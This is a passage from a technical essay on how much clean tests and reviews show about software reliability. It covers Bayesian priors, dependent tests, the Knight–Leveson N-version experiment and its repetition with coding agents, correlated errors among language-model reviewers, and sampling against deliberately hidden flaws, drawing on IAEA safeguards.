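Prior confidence can make up the difference, but it then has to account for nearly all of the final confidence. In the simplest version of the model, an engineer's prior confidence counts as h hours of clean testing that have already taken place. After t₀ hours of actual testing without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is (h + t₀)/(h + t₀ + t). If the engineer wants an even chance of surviving a million hours and can test for only 1,000, h must be 999,000. The engineer must therefore have put the chance of surviving a million hours at just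 under one half before the testing began.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would have to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give a very imprecise estimate, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

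Programmers usually fix flaws as they find them, so a program improves during testing, and statisticians have built models to predict its reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 flaws to meet the requirement for the ten-hour flight, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The flaws that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, as in Adams's data from IBM.

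Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a tester who needs a tenth of a second for each input can test no faster than the computer receives inputs in flight. If a system handles only one input a day and each test still takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's calculation. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also have to check every answer.

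Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far longer tests. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is right and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each output is correct, can be trusted. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

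### If the system may have no flaw

An engineer who thinks the system may be free of flaws can give that possibility some of the prior probability. If p is the prior probability of no flaw, then after n clean tests:

probability of no flaw = p / (p + (1 − p) × S)

S is the average of (1 − x)^n over the failure rates x that a flawed system might have. S is the miss rate of the whole run of tests, so the formula is the same as the one for a clean review.

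How much a run of clean tests shows depends heavily on how often flawed systems fail. Costa describes a prior proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts half of the probability on "never fails" and spreads the rest uniformly over all failure rates. S, the probability that a flawed system passes all n tests, is then 1/(n + 1), and after 1,000 clean tests the probability of no flaw is 99.9%. But this prior assumes that half of all flawed systems fail more than half the time, and developers would have noticed that long before the final tests. If a flawed system would instead fail once in a million tests, S after 1,000 tests is 0.999, and the probability of no flaw barely rises above 50%.

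Even so, the possibility of no flaw greatly changes long-term predictions. Under Laplace's prior, a system that has passed 1,000 tests has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all of the next million. If there is an even chance that it has no flaw, its chance of passing them all is at least 50%, because a system without flaws passes every test.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that this is the right way to use evidence of careful development. Good practice aims to avoid and remove flaws, so it supports a probability that none remain. Safety standards often treat it as showing that any remaining flaws cause failures at some particular low rate, which it doesn't. A high value of p is hard to justify, however. In their 1993 paper they pointed out that even a mathematical proof of correctness may contain errors, and that the proof applies to a formal description of the system, not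 to the real system.

### Choosing the most pessimistic prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. But they may be able to justify one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that this type of aircraft has an accident on at most one flight in ten million". Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that agree with the statement.

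Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows why the remaining doubt matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified aircraft models have one accident per ten million flights and the other 10% have one per 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. Strigini therefore thinks regulators are right to ask for a backup claim, such as "even if the main claim is wrong, the rate is at most one in 10,000". With that backup, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000.

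The same approach works for a bound on the failure rate. Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal g, and wants to know how confident to be, after n clean tests, that its failure rate is below a less demanding bound b. The most pessimistic prior assumes that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, because a rate of exactly g makes a clean run least likely. It assumes that any other system has a rate just above b, because among the unacceptable rates this is the one most likely to survive the tests. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below b is then:

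θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and needs it to be below one in 10,000. By their formula, 10,000 tests without a failure raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 to 88%, and 50,000 raise it to 99.6%.

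### How clean tests can lower confidence

All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao replaced that assumption with a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz, in which the chance of a failure can depend on the result of the previous test. If x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that one failure follows another, the probability of n clean tests is:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1)

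When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of a run without failures is 1 − x, however long the run is. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

A flawed program can pass a long run of tests if a mistake in the test generator keeps it from producing the inputs that cause failures, or if the oracle doesn't recognise failures. In either case, running more of the same tests won't reveal the flaws.

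Each figure in the table is the confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, using the most pessimistic prior. The assessor is the one from the example above, with an added 1% prior probability that the system is unacceptable and its tests are completely dependent. In the last column, the 75% is confidence that the system has no flaw at all.

| Clean tests | Independent tests | 1% doubt about the tests | 1% doubt, 75% on no flaw |
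|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With a 1% doubt about the tests, confidence rises to about 97.5% and then collapses, although the system never fails. There are three possibilities to compare:

1. The system is good and fails once in 100,000 tests. It has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, 37% of passing 100,000, and about one in 22,000 of passing a million.
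2. The system is unacceptable, fails once in 10,000 tests, and the tests are independent. Its chance of a clean run falls much faster, to 37% after 10,000 tests and less than 1% after 50,000.
3. The system is unacceptable and the tests are completely dependent. Its chance of a clean run stays at 99.99%.

Early clean tests raise confidence mostly because they count against the possibility that the system is unacceptable and its tests are independent. After about 50,000 clean tests, that possibility is almost ruled out. The system is then almost certainly either good, or unacceptable with tests that could never have shown a failure. Even a good system would be expected to fail eventually, so each further clean test slightly favours the unacceptable one. After a million tests without a failure, there is reason to suspect that the tests cannot reveal one.

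The effect disappears if the system may have no flaws, because a flawless system is certain to pass a million tests, so clean tests no longer count against it. But the assessor can't use them to tell a flawless system from an unacceptable one with dependent tests, so confidence levels off at θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where φ is the prior probability of positively dependent tests, here 1%. To become more confident, the assessor needs another kind of evidence, such as an independent check of the oracle. If φ is as large as the total doubt about the system, 1 − θ, the tests hardly change the confidence.

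Salako and Zhao compare the bounds that an assessor could claim with 99% confidence after 100,000 clean tests. If the system might be flawless, small doubts about whether the tests are independent weaken the bound only a little. If it can't be flawless and the goal is one failure in 100,000 tests, a 0.35% prior probability of positive dependence weakens the bound from about one failure in 21,000 tests to one in ten. After the clean tests, the probability of dependence is about 1%, which is almost all the doubt that a 99% claim allows.

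The decline doesn't depend on the simple two-rate prior. In their other paper, Salako and Zhao gave three hypothetical assessors a complete prior for the failure rate, with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in the bound, and a 5% probability that the tests were positively dependent. All three became more confident at first but eventually lost their confidence, though the most confident assessor took longer to do so. Allowing for negative dependence, where one failure makes another less likely, had no visible effect.

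The collapse in confidence comes from the most pessimistic prior, which assumes that the tests are dependent only when the system is unacceptable. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the tests are completely dependent, whether or not the system is acceptable. After an enormous number of clean tests, the assessor would be almost sure that the tests were worthless, and confidence would return to the original 75%. Confidence drops below its starting point only if bad tests are more likely when the system is bad. This may well happen, since a team that misunderstands a requirement can build the same mistake into the software and the oracle, but the assessor should have a reason to believe it.

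Salako and Zhao also found that a few failures can help. An assessor who sees one failure among many successes knows that the tests can't all have the same result, so the pessimistic explanation of the successes becomes much less plausible. With enough further clean tests, confidence can approach certainty. In their example of self-driving cars, which nobody expects to be flawless, the goal is at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, and confidence eventually declines if the cars never have one. But each failure greatly increases the number of clean miles the assessor needs. If the failures are isolated and the prior probability of positive dependence is at least as high as the prior confidence in the goal, no amount of clean driving helps.

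Testers can check the oracle before a real failure occurs by planting a flaw in a copy of the system and seeing whether the oracle reports it. This would not reveal whether the tests include the inputs that make the real system fail.

### Predicting the next run

An assessor may be more interested in whether the system will get through its next m demands without failing than in its failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for the worst case. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and assigns a probability to each. For any number of past successes and failures, the formula gives the lowest probability of m successes in a row across all priors consistent with those assignments.

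Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure rate is at most one in 100,000 demands, and has no view on how the remaining 10% of probability is spread over higher rates. Before any testing, the worst case is that the remaining 10% all falls on the system always failing, and the chance of getting through 10,000 demands without a failure is 81%. After 10,000 clean tests, that case is ruled out. An extremely low failure rate is still possible, but a system with such a rate would probably get through the next 10,000 demands too. The worst case is now a rate of about one in 12,000, which is low enough for the system to have had a good chance of passing the tests and high enough that it could well fail in the next 10,000 demands. The chance of getting through those demands is then 88%.

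For a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the same assessor's worst case would be a rate just above one in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior can be pessimistic for one claim and not for another, so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation. Their solution assumes independent tests, and under that assumption the worst-case probability rises with each success, even when the test could not have failed.

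## Reviewers who miss the same flaws

An organisation that isn't sure one reviewer would have found a flaw can ask a second, and then a third. Suppose each misses 30% of flaws. If they err independently, two reviewers together miss 9% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3) and three miss 2.7%. Three clean results would then lower the probability of a flaw from a base rate of 30% to about 1%.

The multiplication goes wrong when reviewers miss flaws for the same reason, just as a long run of tests shows little if one mistake affects every test. Suppose that nobody on the team can see 20% of flaws, perhaps because all the reviewers use the same checklist. These flaws are in a shared blind spot. Each reviewer still misses 30% of flaws overall, made up of the invisible 20% and one in eight of the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Three reviewers together miss:

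0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

The table compares the two teams at a base rate of 30%, assuming at most one flaw and no false alarms.

| Clean reviews | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, shared blind spot | Chance of a flaw, independent | Chance of a flaw, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
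| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% | 0.0003% | 7.9% |

If the team has a shared blind spot, the third through tenth reviewers together lower the chance of a flaw by less than half a percentage point. A worse reviewer from outside the team would help much more. If the outsider misses half of all flaws, independently of the team, a fourth clean result from them would halve the combined miss rate to 10% and lower the chance of a flaw from 8.0% to 4.1%.

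To find out whether reviewers miss the same flaws, the organisation has to give all of them the same planted flaws and count how many everybody missed. Measuring each reviewer's detection rate separately would not reveal the problem, since every reviewer on either team finds 70%. The shared test can still fail, because whoever plants the flaws may have the same blind spot and never think to plant that kind.

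If a team has even a 10% chance of having this blind spot, its ten reviewers will all miss a flaw about 2% of the time on average, more than 3,000 times as often as ten independent reviewers would.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have studied shared mistakes because some safety systems rely on them being rare. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the system acts on the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating an answer as correct whenever both gave it, which also depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

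In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a large test of this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each program to avoid filtering out shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

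Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of these failures came from similar mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of all the mistakes involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove a programmer's individual slips more easily than the misunderstandings that many programmers share. Shared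 mistakes turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

The conclusion annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its inventors, and his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual classroom process, that 200 tests were too few, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the mistakes before the programs were accepted. In their own six-version experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 mistakes removed before acceptance.

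Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical mistakes but hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different mistakes can cause failures on the same inputs. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the program. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to UCLA's and had one of the critics among its researchers, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

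Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, since their critics offered no evidence that a stricter process makes failures independent. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the independence assumption failed for one problem, and their data also show that voting helps. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, about a seventeenth as often. Their published failure rates imply that a vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

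Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language-model systems that write and run code by themselves. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake occurred in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

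Voting helped here too, but very unevenly. It cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs never failed. The other groups averaged about 416 failures and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group had made, but not the common mistake when two of the three had made it.

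### Why separate work leads to the same mistakes

Keeping people apart stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why with a model of programs that fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the model works equally well for people looking for flaws.

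Give each flaw a difficulty θ, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses it. Suppose that for any particular flaw the reviewers really do err independently, so the chance that two of them both miss it is θ². Writing E for the average over all flaws:

miss rate of one reviewer = E(θ)

miss rate of two reviewers = E(θ²) = E(θ)² + variance of θ

The same formula applied earlier to a single search twice as long. Two reviewers do as well as independence predicts only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Otherwise, a flaw that one reviewer missed is more likely to be a hard one, so the other reviewer is more likely to have missed it too. In the blind-spot example, θ, the probability that a reviewer misses a given flaw, is 1 for a fifth of flaws and 0.125 for the rest, so its variance is 0.1225. Adding that to 0.09, the probability that both would miss a flaw if their misses were independent,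 gives the 21.3% in the table.

With n reviewers the miss rate is E(θⁿ), where θ is the chance that a single reviewer misses a given flaw. As in a long search, almost all the flaws that a large team misses are the hardest ones. Similarly, Littlewood notes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant hardware components do worse than independence predicts whenever their chance of failure varies with operating conditions.

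### Choosing different methods

The variance can't be negative, so two reviewers who use the same method can never do better than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams whose managers make them work in different ways. If θ_A is a flaw's difficulty for someone using method A, and θ_B its difficulty for someone using method B, then:

miss rate of one reviewer of each kind = E(θ_A) × E(θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

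The covariance measures whether flaws that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the flaws that are hard for A are mostly easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two reviewers together miss fewer flaws than independent reviewers would.

Littlewood and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in railway signalling. Psychologists planted eight faults in each of two simulated signalling programs, using faults that real contractors had made. They trained some computer science students to check the code by reading it and others to test it by running it. On average, the 27 checkers in the results missed 43% of the faults and the 36 testers missed 48%. The table shows what two people working together would miss, calculated from the share of students who missed each fault.

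| Pair | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Although testers were worse than checkers at finding faults, replacing one of two checkers with a tester lowers the chance that both reviewers miss a fault. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another by 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers. Much of the difference came from faults in the labels for train routes, which checkers usually missed and testers usually caught. However, there were only 16 faults, and the benefit was much larger in one program than in the other, where the covariance between testers' and checkers' miss rates was slightly positive.

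A short proof shows that mixing methods is a good default. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, and expanding the square gives:

E(θ_A × θ_B) ≤ [E(θ_A²) + E(θ_B²)] / 2

The right-hand side is the average of the miss rates for a pair of A reviewers and a pair of B reviewers, so a mixed pair's miss rate is no higher than that average. If the two same-method pairs are equally good, a mixed pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that when five reviews are divided among three equally good methods, a 2–2–1 split beats 3–1–1, given some further assumptions about the methods being interchangeable. If one method is far better than the other, two reviewers using the better one may beat a mixed pair.

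Separation can also leave mistakes undetected. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used separately written versions of software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, who often catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other. Reviewers who never speak to the designers may likewise all misunderstand what the system is supposed to do.

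### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists of flaws gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch has tags.

Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws and Ben finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 12, which suggests that he finds half of all flaws. If his 10 are half of the total, there are 20:

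estimated total = Ana's flaws × Ben's flaws / flaws on both lists = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

They have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that Ben is as likely to find a flaw that Ana missed as one that she found. If some flaws are harder to find than others, he is less likely to find the ones she missed. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, each of which either reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer will find 18 flaws, and 13 of those will be found by both, which gives an estimated total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Between them they will have found 23, so they will think that two remain when there are 17.

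The error comes from the same variance as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If p is a flaw's chance of being found by a given reviewer, then on average, roughly:

estimated total = true total × E(p)² / E(p²)

On the railway data, two checkers would estimate about 13 faults when 16 had been planted. A checker and a tester use different methods and have a negative covariance, so they would estimate about 17. Flaws that neither reviewer can see are a worse problem, because they don't affect the estimate at all. If the program that Ana and Ben reviewed had ten more flaws that neither could see, their lists would be the same and their estimate would still be 20.

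If Ana and Ben both find nothing, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which has no value. Their lists would be empty if there were no flaws, but also if there were flaws they both missed. Statisticians often add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, then subtract one from the result. With two empty lists this gives (1 × 1 / 1) − 1, or zero, however bad the reviewers are.

Ana and Ben can still use their earlier work to estimate how often they miss flaws. Ben found half of the flaws Ana found, and Ana found six of Ben's 10, so Ben misses about 50%, Ana about 40%, and the two together about 20%. If 30% of similar programs have a flaw and both reviewers pass one, the chance that it has a flaw falls to about 8%. The true chance is probably higher, because the same variance that makes the estimated total too low also makes the miss rates too low.

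### Language models as reviewers

An organisation can now run dozens of AI reviewers on the same item, but they often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

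Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. An organisation that picks the best models from several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

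The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while a review depends on how often both miss the same flaw. The figure applies directly when a model judges another model's answer by comparing it with its own. If the judge errs on 40% of the questions that the other model gets wrong, and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge will accept 24% of the other model's wrong answers. If they matched only at the random rate, it would accept 13%. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

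*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some direct evidence of how large a shared blind spot can be. It reports that all 37 models in one comparison got the same 160 questions wrong, out of about 12,000. If each model had independently missed half of the questions, the chance of all 37 missing a given question would have been less than one in 100 billion. The true blind spot was smaller than 160 questions, because in some cases the models had agreed on a good answer and the test's answer was wrong.

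Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure among AI agents can look like genuine agreement, and suggests treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. But good reviewers will also all report no flaws when there are none, so unanimity alone can't show whether the reviewers missed something. Testing the same models on planted flaws would show how often they all miss the same one.

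Mixing AI reviewers seems to help. In Litvak's test with planted errors, the other systems together caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best system missed. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet company uses language models to search its own code for security flaws. A single run found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. Cloudflare reports that different models found different shares of the flaws in the same code, but doesn't say how much a second model added beyond what another run of the first would have found.

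Cloudflare uses one model to search the code and a different one to check the flaws it reports. The second model can throw out false alarms, but it has nothing to check when the first finds nothing. To lower the miss rate, a company has to let different models search the same code.

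## Flaws placed to avoid the reviewer

The cases so far assume that reviewers miss flaws by chance, even when they share a blind spot. But someone who wants a flaw to go unnoticed can look for that blind spot and put the flaw there. Finding no flaws is then weaker evidence that there are none, and how much weaker depends on what that person knows about the review.

### Choosing the place

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 30 of a program's 100 files and always recognises a flaw in a file he reads. If one accidental flaw is equally likely to be in any file, he misses it 70% of the time. But if he reads the same 30 files every time, a dishonest programmer who knows this can put the flaw in one of the other 70, and the reviewer will always miss it.

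The reviewer can bring the chance of escape back to 70% by drawing the 30 files at random. Every file then has a 30% chance of being drawn, so a programmer who knows the method still can't find a safer place. The reviewer can't do better with 30 files, because a programmer who hid the flaw in a random file would escape 70% of the time against any selection. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, treat the inspection of nuclear material in the same way. The violator picks the plan most likely to escape detection, and the inspector picks the test that makes that chance as low as possible.

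Random selection is less effective against deliberate flaws if some files are more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose 60% of accidental flaws are in 20 complicated files. The reviewer always reads those 20 and draws ten more at random from the remaining 80. He now misses only 35% of accidental flaws, but a programmer who knows the plan will put a deliberate flaw in one of the 80, where the reviewer will miss it 87.5% of the time. The miss rate against an informed opponent depends on the file the reviewer is least likely to read.

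The programmer must also be unable to move the flaw after learning which files the reviewer has drawn. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, face this problem when a country borrows material from another site to fill a gap during an inspection. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes two remedies. Inspectors can visit several sites at about the same time, so nobody can show them the same material twice. They can also arrive on a random date at short notice, at plants whose operators already send in their figures.

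### How many items to check

If the programmer places several flaws, the reviewer needs to find only one of them to know that something is wrong. With five flaws in different files, the chance that a random draw of 30 misses the first is 70/100. If it does, the 30 files are all among the other 99, so the chance of missing the second is 69/99, and so on:

70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 × 66/96 ≈ 16%

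With ten flaws the chance is about 2%. Someone who needs only one flaw should therefore place only one.

The same reasoning gives the number of items to check. Let N be the number of items, r the number with flaws, n the number checked and β the acceptable chance of missing every flaw. When r is small compared with N, each fraction in the product is close to 1 − n/N, so:

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/r))

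To keep the chance of missing every flaw in 100 files to 5%, the reviewer has to read about 95 files if there is one flaw, 46 if there are five and 26 if there are ten. These figures come from an approximation that errs on the safe side; the exact answer for five flaws is 45. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that it never requires more than three extra checks in cases that matter for nuclear safeguards.

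The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material to check. A flaw here is a container that holds less than the operator's records state. The IAEA can calculate r because a country that wants a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, which the agency puts at 8 kg for plutonium. A manual published by the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a store of 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. To avoid detection, the country would empty as few containers as possible, which means 22. For a 5% miss rate, the manual gives 48 checks, while the current formula, which rounds r up to a whole number, gives 46. If each container held 8 kg, emptying one would be enough, and inspectors would have to check 342 of the 360.

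If 46 checks find nothing wrong, that is strong evidence that nobody has emptied 22 containers but weak evidence that no container is empty, because the checks would miss a single empty one 87% of the time. The agency also often accepts a higher chance of missing 22 empty containers. Its glossary lists common detection targets of 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 4, 12 and 36 checks in this store.

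Software reviewers usually have no such minimum. An attacker may need only one hidden way into a program, so r is 1 and the reviewer has to read nearly everything.

### A few large thefts or many small ones

A thief could also take a little from many containers. Inspectors would then be more likely to check a container with something missing, but less likely to notice the loss, because their instruments are imprecise. The IAEA flags a container if the measured amount is more than three standard deviations (a measure of the instrument's typical error) below the declared amount. If one standard deviation is 15% of the declared amount, the IAEA flags only containers that measure below 55% of that amount.

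The table shows the trade-off for a uranium plant in the 1982 manual. The plant has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. The manual's plan has 470 rough checks and 96 accurate ones. The instrument errors of 15% and 2% come from an example in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021). The calculation counts only alarms from containers that the thief has opened.

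| Containers opened | Share taken from each | Chance that 470 rough checks detect it | Chance that 96 accurate checks detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 95% | 45% |
| 150 | 50% | 99% | 70% |
| 375 | 20% | 24% | 95% |
| 750 | 10% | 13% | over 99% |

Inspectors who used only the rough instrument would very probably miss a thief who took a fifth of the material from 375 containers. With the accurate instrument they would catch that thief, but they check only 96 containers with it, so they have a 45% chance of catching one who empties 75 containers. If the thief instead takes 2.5% from each of 3,000 containers, the accurate checks have only a 58% chance of detecting the theft.

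For thefts that small, the inspectors compare the total of their measurements with the operator's records, because many small shortages add up. Extra measurements reduce the random errors but not the systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high. The IAEA's manual warns that there may therefore be no sample large enough to reach the target.

A thief can also divide the theft between several stores, but this doesn't help if inspectors use the formula in each store and recognise every short container they check. If two stores each supply half of the 1,500 kg, each has a miss rate of √β, so the overall miss rate is β. In the manual's three examples of dividing the theft among seven groups of containers, the overall miss rate is between 4.3% and 4.9%. The manual also reports that a calculation which treats inspector and thief as opponents in a game gives nearly the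 same sample sizes.

With realistic instruments, dividing the theft does help the thief. In an example from Bevill and colleagues with four groups of plutonium containers, inspectors have at least a 90.8% chance of detecting a theft from any single group, but only an 84.6% chance if the thief combines material from several. In their uranium example, which uses invented figures that they call representative, inspectors have an 11.2% chance of detecting the thief's best combination. A clean result from that inspection would have a likelihood ratio of 0.89, so it would hardly change anyone's beliefs.

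### Choosing the kind of flaw

The thief who takes a little from many containers is exploiting the instrument as well as the selection. In a review, one flaw escapes either because nobody looks at it or because someone looks and doesn't recognise it:

miss rate = 1 − chance of checking the item × chance of recognising the flaw

Drawing items at random raises the chance that a reviewer checks the place they would otherwise be least likely to check, but it has no effect on their chance of recognising a flaw there. An attacker who knows how reviewers work can choose a kind of flaw that they rarely recognise. Search power measured on accidental flaws, or on planted copies of them, will then be higher than the search power for the attacker's flaw.

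Suppose the reviewer of the 100 files recognises 80% of ordinary flaws but only 5% of disguised ones. The table gives the probability of a flaw when the reviewer finds none, assuming a base rate of 30% and at most one flaw.

| Source of the flaw | 30 fixed files | 30 random files | All 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| Attacker who knows the checklist | 30% | 25% | 8% |
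| Attacker who also disguises the flaw | 30% | 30% | 29% |

A clean result from the fixed checklist is no evidence against a flaw placed by an attacker who knows the checklist. If the reviewer chooses files at random instead, a clean result is as informative about an ordinary flaw placed by an attacker as about an accidental one. But choosing files at random, or even reading every file, does little to reveal a disguised flaw. If flaws may be disguised, a clean result supports only the claim that the program has no flaw of the kinds the reviewer can recognise.

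After a clean result, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from disguised flaws, just as a tool that catches only one type of flaw leaves mostly the other type. If a disguised flaw was a tenth as likely as an accidental one beforehand, it is about half as likely once the same reviewer has read all 100 files and found nothing. (Inspection may also affect whether anyone tries to hide a flaw at all, which these figures leave out.)

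Choosing the method at random can help when different methods catch different kinds of flaw. Suppose one tool finds 90% of type A flaws and no type B flaws, and another tool does the reverse. An attacker who knows which tool the reviewer will run can always avoid detection by planting the type it misses. If the reviewer picks a tool by tossing a coin, a flaw of either type has a 45% chance of being detected. Running both tools raises that chance to 90%. A flaw of a type that neither tool can detect will go undetected in every case.

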